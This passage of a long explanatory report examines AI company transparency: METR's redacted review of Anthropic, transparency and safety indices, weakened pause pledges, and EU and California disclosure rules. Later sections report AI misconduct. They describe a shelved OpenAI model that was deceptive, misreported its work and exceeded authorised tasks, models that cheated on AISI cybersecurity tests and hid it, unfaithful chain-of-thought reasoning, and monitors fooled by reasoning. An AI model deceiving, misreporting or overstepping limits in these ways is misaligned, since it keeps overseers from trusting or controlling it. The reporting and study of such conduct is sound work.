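METR also compared what Anthropic told the public about this acceleration in August with what it wrote privately. The public version of the risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL reported that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

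The public statement was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the private version would have formed a different view.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI research meant to give early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public could not have learned about Anthropic's private doubts from what it published, however carefully they read it. This is the strongest argument for inspection among METR's findings in 2026.

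### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report on the acceleration was about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which findings depended on it.

According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress. METR had found no convincing evidence that a lack of computation, data or new methods would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view had changed several times as it received more detail, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment. Outside experts might interpret the same evidence differently, but they can't see it.

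Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

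METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. It explained that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers can't assess that evidence, reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions, they have to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thinks they should.

McCandlish's defence is reasonable for research methods, since publishing ways to speed up progress would help careless developers as much as careful ones. It is weaker for evidence that shows the pace of progress without revealing the cause, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of that kind. Still, the company doesn't seem to have been mainly protecting its reputation, since it let METR publish the embarrassing comparison with the private August report two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

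### Employee-level access

METR did the October review and the November study under older terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It wanted to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

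| METR's work | What it can use | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Leave silently or redact information about itself, but not block the report |
| October review | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| November study | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information |
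| Employee-level access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

The new terms are much better for readers because METR can say when it thinks a redaction was made for a bad reason, without revealing what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

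Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

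Some of the information that remains off limits may matter for safety. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. METR may still have to do without such information or leave it out of its published reports.

### Inspection by consent

A company with something to hide can decline to invite inspectors. By the economists' argument about unraveling, its refusal should look suspicious once its rivals have let inspectors in, but outsiders won't see a refusal if the company can withdraw from an inspection without announcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this made them worry about the evaluators' independence.

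METR's funding gives it some independence from the companies it evaluates. It takes no payment for its evaluations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Companies give it free use of their models, which has some value, but access to internal data is harder to replace, because no donor can supply Anthropic's. A reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

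There are also few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 660 years to read them all. Anthropic used an automated filter to select 9.2 million and had Claude review those. Reading that selection would still take the six people almost 13 years. Inspectors also have to sample or use AI, and may then overlook some of the same things as the company.

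Even with a large team of evaluators, the public would have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and companies can't get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Six weeks after Cotra wrote this in September, METR published a report that, by its own account, fell short of this standard. Readers have some reasons to trust METR, which has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments and disclosed disagreements within its own team. But they can't tell from that record whether METR read the redacted evidence correctly.

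### What a compulsory audit would change

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't send its inspectors away, the law entitles them to see its records, and regulators can order it to change its practices. METR can't demand a document or make Anthropic fix anything. It can, however, tell the public much more than a bank inspector can, because American bank regulators generally keep inspection reports confidential.

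An audit requirement such as the one in Illinois means a company must have an audit, but it doesn't guarantee a good one, especially if the company selects and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

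A state could do the same for AI by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee on all large developers, so the evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Deciding what they should check would be harder. A factory's emissions have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, but there is no settled way to measure the risk that people will lose control of an AI model. An auditor might only confirm that a company had followed its own framework, which a company can do while relying on a weak survey. METR's invitation allowed it to investigate a broader question, how fast AI was speeding up research, which a list of legal requirements might not have included.

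Congress could also use its legal powers to see redacted material. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. If lawmakers kept it confidential, they could have other experts check METR's reading of the evidence without giving Anthropic's rivals the roadmap that McCandlish fears.

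## Whether competition explains what companies withhold

Evaluators such as METR study a few companies in depth, but testing the critics' claim about competition also requires comparing many companies and the kinds of information they withhold. If companies mainly fear their rivals, they should withhold what rivals could use, such as training methods, and be fairly open about everything else. Two scorecards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, allow a rough version of this test.

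### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing the size of its training data and another for explaining how it deletes users' data on request. The score measures how much a company discloses, so a company with poor safeguards could still do well by describing them fully.

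The team asked 23 companies to write a report covering every indicator, and seven agreed. For another six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage.

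The other companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or didn't reply. One said it wasn't an AI developer, one said its staff were too busy, and one said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. None of the three mentioned rivals, though a company may not give its real reason.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score | Change since 2024 | Main customers | Who wrote the first report |
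|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Consumers | Company |
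| Alibaba | 26 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Both | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Consumers | Researchers |

On average, companies met only 15% of the indicators on the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They met 25% of the indicators on how much people use the model and for what purposes, and 26% of those on computation. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final training run used. Companies were much more open about their rules for users (69%) and about protections for the products and businesses that build on a model (75%).

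The companies were also more willing to publish results that help sell a model. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work.

### How much disclosure fell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It then fell to just under 41 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

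The averages exaggerate how much companies changed, because the researchers changed how they measured. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

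The group of companies also changed between 2024 and 2025. The nine companies that the team scored in both years fell by only about 6 points on average, while the published average fell by 17. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Changes also varied widely among the nine, with big gains at IBM and Writer and steep losses at Meta and Mistral.

Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and the amount of computation it used, but in 2025 it gave neither. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, although every rival knew about its partnership with Microsoft. Meta had previously given the number of chips it used for training, but for Llama 4 it gave only their type and total running time. These examples show that some companies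 became more secretive, but there are too few of them to show how much the industry changed.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. In October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest, and in November *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cited that edition's results.

### Trade secrets and other reasons for silence

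Companies often say they withhold information because of competition. Anthropic replied to 27 of the indicators with the same sentence, calling the information proprietary and citing its competitive advantage. Google was more specific. It worried that figures on computation and architecture would reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer its models, and that details of its training data would help people plant harmful material in it.

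The leading companies' scores fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic met 3 of the 34 indicators on resources, where most of the trade secrets are, and 43 of the other 66. OpenAI met at most 3 of the 34 and at least 32 of the others. xAI also met at most 3 of the 34, but no more than 14 of the others. If xAI had guarded only its trade secrets, it would have disclosed far more.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits could also explain the silence about training data, but companies are just as quiet about data they have licensed, where they have much less to fear from a copyright claim. Only IBM named its sources when the index's researchers asked for the five largest sources of licensed data. Confidential contracts don't explain the low score either, because the researchers generally gave a point to companies that clearly stated that a contract stopped them from answering.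 The remaining explanations are that companies fear rivals could buy the same data, or that they lack interest in answering.

Companies also withhold information that would be of little use to a rival. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, don't explain whether they remove a user's data from the training data when the user asks them to delete it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. If a model has seen the questions in training, a high score may partly reflect memory, so a company with a large overlap would look worse for admitting it. Companies publish few risk tests for a similar reason. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help sales, while evidence of a risk can help someone sue the company.

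Avoiding embarrassment and liability is also a commercial reason for silence, so these omissions support the critics' broader claim that openness doesn't benefit companies commercially, but not the companies' claim that secrecy protects valuable methods.

*ES-Trace* (2026) found that model cards neglect subjects with even less obvious commercial value. It examined 26 models that can write code and rated their cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including how companies obtained the data and treated the people who worked on it. The average rating was 1.77 out of 5, and in 55% of cases the card had no relevant information. Most of the neglected aspects were social or concerned labour. Disclosure varied mainly by model family, as it would if each developer had its own habits.

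### Company priorities and the value of a secret

Wan and colleagues also attribute most of the variation to individual companies' priorities. IBM met all 34 indicators on resources, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Overall, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so the market doesn't force companies to be either secretive or open.

But competition can affect companies differently, because some have more valuable secrets. IBM told the researchers that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million. Leading models cost hundreds of millions. Suppose customers would pay any developer an extra $20 million in total for full disclosure. A company whose methods are worth $2 million to rivals would publish them, but one whose methods are worth $200 million would not, even if both cared equally about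 transparency.

Consistent with this account, Wan and colleagues report that the developers whose models probably took the most computation, according to outside estimates, disclose the least about that computation. Midjourney and Mistral fit the account less well, because neither builds the largest models, yet both disclosed almost nothing about how they made theirs.

The team scored five large developers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers have no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

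Both explanations probably apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. They compete for the same customers, got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and disclosed almost nothing about the resources behind their models. Anthropic scored 11 points more than OpenAI overall, and at least 8 of those points came from subjects other than resources. Competition may therefore discourage both companies from disclosing much about data and computation, while each decides for itself how much to disclose about risks, usage and policies.

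### Business customers

Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and those that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build a product on it.

All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which helps a company's score. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Part of this gap doesn't come from the reports. The companies that wrote them also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that researchers could check just as easily without a company's help, such as whether it had released the model's weights. These companies seem somewhat more open in general.

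Comparing only companies that wrote their own reports reduces this problem. The four business-focused companies still averaged 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. But Amazon, the only one of the four in the Frontier Model Forum, scored 39, slightly less than Google. The other three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, build smaller models and have secrets that are less valuable. With so few companies, nobody can tell whether these three disclose more because of their customers or because rivals have less to gain from copying them.

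### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-. Meta got a D+, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Z.ai got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral got a D-. The Transparency Index covers all of these companies except Z.ai and ranks them in a broadly similar order, with Anthropic first and Mistral and xAI last. Two teams asking different questions found large differences between companies that compete in the same market.

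However, some of the Safety Index's ten information-sharing indicators don't measure disclosure. The Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another covers lobbying on AI safety laws, so a company could publish everything about its models and still lose marks for opposing a bill. Readers can't remove these two indicators and recalculate the grades, because the experts each chose their own weights.

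Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey. Answering was one of the ten indicators, so they lost marks for not responding, much as customers would mark down a company that won't disclose, according to the unraveling argument. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral is known for open models, which people can download and modify, but people who download a model's weights still can't see how the company tested it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of their models in the Transparency Index, and the three companies averaged only 30 points.

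The comparisons of specific documents are more useful than the grades. Only Anthropic published both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a specification, xAI published some system prompts, and the other six published neither. A system prompt mostly consists of instructions on how to treat users, so trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding one, especially when a leading competitor publishes its own.

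### Weakened pledges to pause

The Safety Index also has evidence that competition affects what companies promise. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause work unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

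If each developer will pause only when the others do, none of them has to go first. A clause with this condition is clear evidence for the critics' view that companies consider their rivals when they write safety rules. But a company that would rather not pause anyway could use the same clause as an excuse, so the wording doesn't show whether competition is the real reason.

Dropping a promise is also different from hiding that it was dropped. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's account of a revision mentioned the changes. It traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to announce 64% of the changes under a strict standard, which required the account to make clear what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient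 standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, they failed to announce 30%.

Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment. By the strict standard, they failed to announce 70% of these changes and 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Busy staff will sometimes forget to list a change, but Zhu notes that being busy wouldn't make them forget the weakening changes more often. Fear of rivals doesn't explain the difference either. A rival can compare two published versions, so it would learn nothing new from a list of the changes. The list would mainly help customers, journalists and officials, who are less likely to compare the versions themselves.

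Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so readers could see exactly how it had weakened its pledge to pause. xAI revised its framework four times without saying what had changed. Both companies face strong competition, so competition alone can't explain why only Anthropic disclosed its changes.

Zhu's percentages depend on many judgments about wording. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually. No second person coded the changes independently. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker, which raises the 75% figure somewhat.

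### Late and missing system cards

Competition can also affect when a company publishes. Haste to release the model could explain why Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late. If a card takes three weeks to finish and a company delays a model's release until then, competitors have three more weeks to win customers. Protecting trade secrets can't explain the card's lateness, since rivals got to read it anyway.

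Haste needs a different remedy from trade secrecy. Requiring companies to publish each card with its model would take each company some time, but it wouldn't put any of them behind a competitor that had to follow the same rule. The rule wouldn't cover a model like GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a card, if companies could still decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic published its long card for Claude Opus 4 with the model in May 2025, only weeks after these two releases, so competition didn't make it impossible to publish on time.

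### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, because of its own safety tests. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

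OpenAI's decision to postpone the launch is evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument, in which a company under competitive pressure releases whatever it has. OpenAI could have postponed without giving a reason, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, publicly explained where the model fell short.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so releasing the model could have lost OpenAI customers. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that since July two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face and another had got into Australia's health system database. Another misbehaving model would have been especially damaging after that. A better test of OpenAI's priorities would be a model that pleased customers but endangered other people.

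The public learned less than it would from a good system card. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports didn't name the evaluations. Companies normally publish a card when they release a model, so outsiders may never see full results for a model that a company shelves. Those results could be especially useful to other developers, who might be about to make the same mistake.

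### Separating competition from other causes

What a company discloses about its retired models can help show why it withholds information. Methods lose their value to rivals within a few years, while a copyright claim or an embarrassing test result can do harm for longer. If a company publishes the size and training methods of its retired models but still won't list their data, it is probably more worried about lawsuits than about rivals. If it publishes nothing about any of them, it may simply not care about disclosure.

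A company that worries only about competitors can still show its risk tests to an evaluator bound by confidentiality. If it refuses, it probably has another reason. Comparing a company's public and private reports, as METR did with Anthropic's two August reports, can also help show whether competition explains what is withheld. If only the private report expresses doubt about whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, competition is a weaker explanation for the omission, because that doubt would help rivals much less than a training method would.

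The Transparency Index could test the critics' claim more directly if it kept more of the same questions from year to year. Before scoring, people outside the companies could rate each question by how much the answer would help a rival. Researchers could then follow companies as their market positions changed. If competition is the main cause, a company that catches up with the leaders should become more secretive about the answers that would help rivals and stay about as open on the rest. Only nine questions have stayed the same since 2023, which is too few for this test.

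## What can be explained about a model, and who should be told

A company can usually explain only in part why its model gave a particular answer, because researchers understand only fragments of what a trained network computes. The company does know other things, such as how much training data it used, but disclosing them might help rivals or attackers. A law that requires companies to "explain" their models has to treat these two cases differently.

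### Tracing an answer through the network

Interpretability researchers can sometimes work out how a model reached an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this for a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it added 36 and 59. They could learn little from individual processing units, because one unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. So they trained a second network to represent the model's activity as millions of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. They then estimated how strongly each feature affected later ones. Researchers check a chain of features by switching some off and seeing whether the answer changes as they predicted.

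The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated that its last digit must be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyze. The second network only approximates the first, so a chain of features may partly describe the approximation. Work like this is much better at showing that something is happening in a model than at ruling it out. If researchers look for a plan to deceive and find none, one may still exist in the part of the computation they can't read.

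Newer tools are quicker to use. One from Anthropic, which translates a network's internal state into English, indicated that an early version of Mythos 5.1 was inventing an experiment. This was easy to believe because the model had no way to run one. But the tool can also produce a plausible sentence that is wrong, and investigators may have no similar way to check its output about the model's aims.

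Even an accurate tool can mislead people who use it to search for rare problems. Suppose a model is deceptive in 10 answers out of 10,000, and a tool flags 90% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9 deceptive answers and about 100 honest ones, so only about one flag in 12 is right. The tool still helps investigators, who have about 109 answers to check instead of 10,000, but the company shouldn't publish the number of flags as the number of deceptive answers.

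### What a model writes about its reasoning

A model's chain of thought is better evidence of how the model works than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model can use the chain of thought as working notes, and on a hard problem it may need to. But these notes may leave out some of what affected the answer.

In April 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers, by giving them hints about the answers to test questions. If a model answers B to a chemistry question without a hint and C when a hint points to C, but its reasoning mentions only chemistry, a reader will think chemistry led it to C. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint did change the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment,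 the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often made up arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore probably overstate how often the reasoning is useless, but they still show that a reader can't rely on it to be complete.

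The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found similar gaps in its cybersecurity tests. It ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems unrelated to the task. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. When testers asked about it, fewer than half of the models' answers both named what they had done and called it wrong. Some models considered whether an action counted as cheating and then took it anyway.

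Reading a model's written reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made actions it should have questioned seem justified. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The 51% figure comes from one pair of models in one simulation. In other tests, according to Exame, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they missed when they saw only the actions.

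Using another company's model as the monitor might have helped distinguish between these explanations. But OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If OpenAI did this to stop competitors from copying the reasoning, it weakened a safety test to protect a trade secret.

AISI expects this kind of evidence to get worse. Its May 2026 study, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, described how oversight of AI systems could erode. AISI then tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something wrong. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A company that promises to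 watch its models by reading their reasoning may therefore have to find another method.

### What a duty to explain could demand

A law can require a company to disclose facts about how it made its model, which an inspector can check against the company's records. An order to explain why the model gives the answers it does wouldn't be useful, because the company would have to guess.

It can also require test results, with enough detail for readers to interpret them. Readers need to know whether the company checked for cheating, because a model that cheats can look more capable than it is. They also need to know how often the model suspected a test, because a good result means less if the model may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI found that six models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model.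 In the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding product, Codex, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%, according to Exame.

The law could also require a company to state what it doesn't understand about its model. A useful statement would list specific results that the company had tried and failed to explain. A general sentence such as "AI models are not fully understood" would be true of every model and wouldn't help readers. OpenAI's system card, for example, reports that the monitor got worse when it saw the reasoning, but doesn't explain why. OpenAI could have added whether it looked for the cause and what it ruled out. Companies would be tempted to keep such lists short, and only someone with access to their internal records could tell what was missing.

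Publishing all of this could help rivals copy the model or show attackers a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, such as a monitor that misses half of all violations. A company could more safely give such details to a regulator that keeps them confidential.

### How the EU sorts information by reader

The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell different audiences different things. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on a model the information they need to understand it, and publish a summary of the training content. They have until August 2027 to do this for models released before the rules began. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations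 to train.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into a standard form and adds a separate report on risks for the models with systemic risk.

| Item | AI Office | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General type and main design choices, on request | General type | Nothing required |
| Training computation | A figure, on request | Nothing required | Nothing required |
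| Data sources | Kinds of source, amounts, and how the developer obtained and selected the data, on request | Kinds of source and how the developer cleaned the data | Summary naming the main websites and large public datasets |
| Energy use | Energy used in training, on request | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Risk tests | Full report, for models with systemic risk | Nothing specific, though they can ask about a model's limits | A shortened report, if people need it to assess or reduce the risks |

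Developers tell business customers much less than they tell the AI Office, partly because a customer can also be a competitor. Microsoft, for instance, builds products on OpenAI's models and also trains its own. A developer has to assume that anything it tells all its business customers will reach its rivals.

The form also gives some readers ranges where others get exact figures, because one number can reveal another. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so

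*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Heron, the invented model with four kinds of reader, has 1.2 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. If it uses all its parameters on every token, the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is the figure that the code reserves for the AI Office. A business customer knows only that Heron has more than 1 trillion parameters. The public summary puts the text in a range, in this case more than 10 trillion tokens. From these, the customer can work out only that training took more than 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, which makes outside estimates rougher still.

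Energy use can also reveal how much computation went into training a model. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew one kilowatt, training Heron would take about 167 million chip-hours and 167 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A rival that knew the type of chip could estimate the computation from the electricity used. That is a reason to keep the figure for one model confidential, but a company could still publish its total energy use for the year. Researchers who study the climate effects of AI would learn a good deal from that total.

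The public summary is more detailed about websites than about anything else. The European Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They must also name large public datasets, but not the copyright holders who sold them a licence. Leaving out those names protects the information a rival would want most, because a rival can visit any public website but might not know that a certain archive is for sale.

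The list helps large publishers more than individuals. A developer that scraped 20 million domains would name 2 million of them, and an illustrator's small portfolio site would probably be among the other 18 million. The illustrator couldn't tell from the list whether the developer had used the site.

Disclosing different information to different readers lets someone outside the company see exact figures without giving them to competitors. But the AI Office has to ask for most of these figures, and the public can't check them, so people have to trust the office to ask good questions and act on the answers.

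### California's summary for everyone

California's AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system that Californians can use. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and the requirement began on January 1, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected it.

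The law applies much more widely than SB 53. It has no threshold for revenue or computation, and it covers free products and systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems solely for security, systems solely for operating aircraft, and systems that only federal agencies use for national security or defence. But it doesn't require disclosure of a model's weights or architecture, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), and it sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

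A developer's closest rival can read the same document as everyone else, so the developer has to write it with that rival in mind, and the first summaries are vague as a result. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) looks at those from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's groups are similarly broad. An artist who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok trained on a particular drawing might find a source and a period to investigate, but not a list of works.

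Popular AI is a blog, and a comparison of two summaries is not a systematic study. A systematic study could give readers practical questions, such as whether a model was trained on medical journals or on users' private chats, and count how many they could answer from each company's summary. It could then do the same with the EU summaries, which have to name websites.

### xAI's claim to a trade secret

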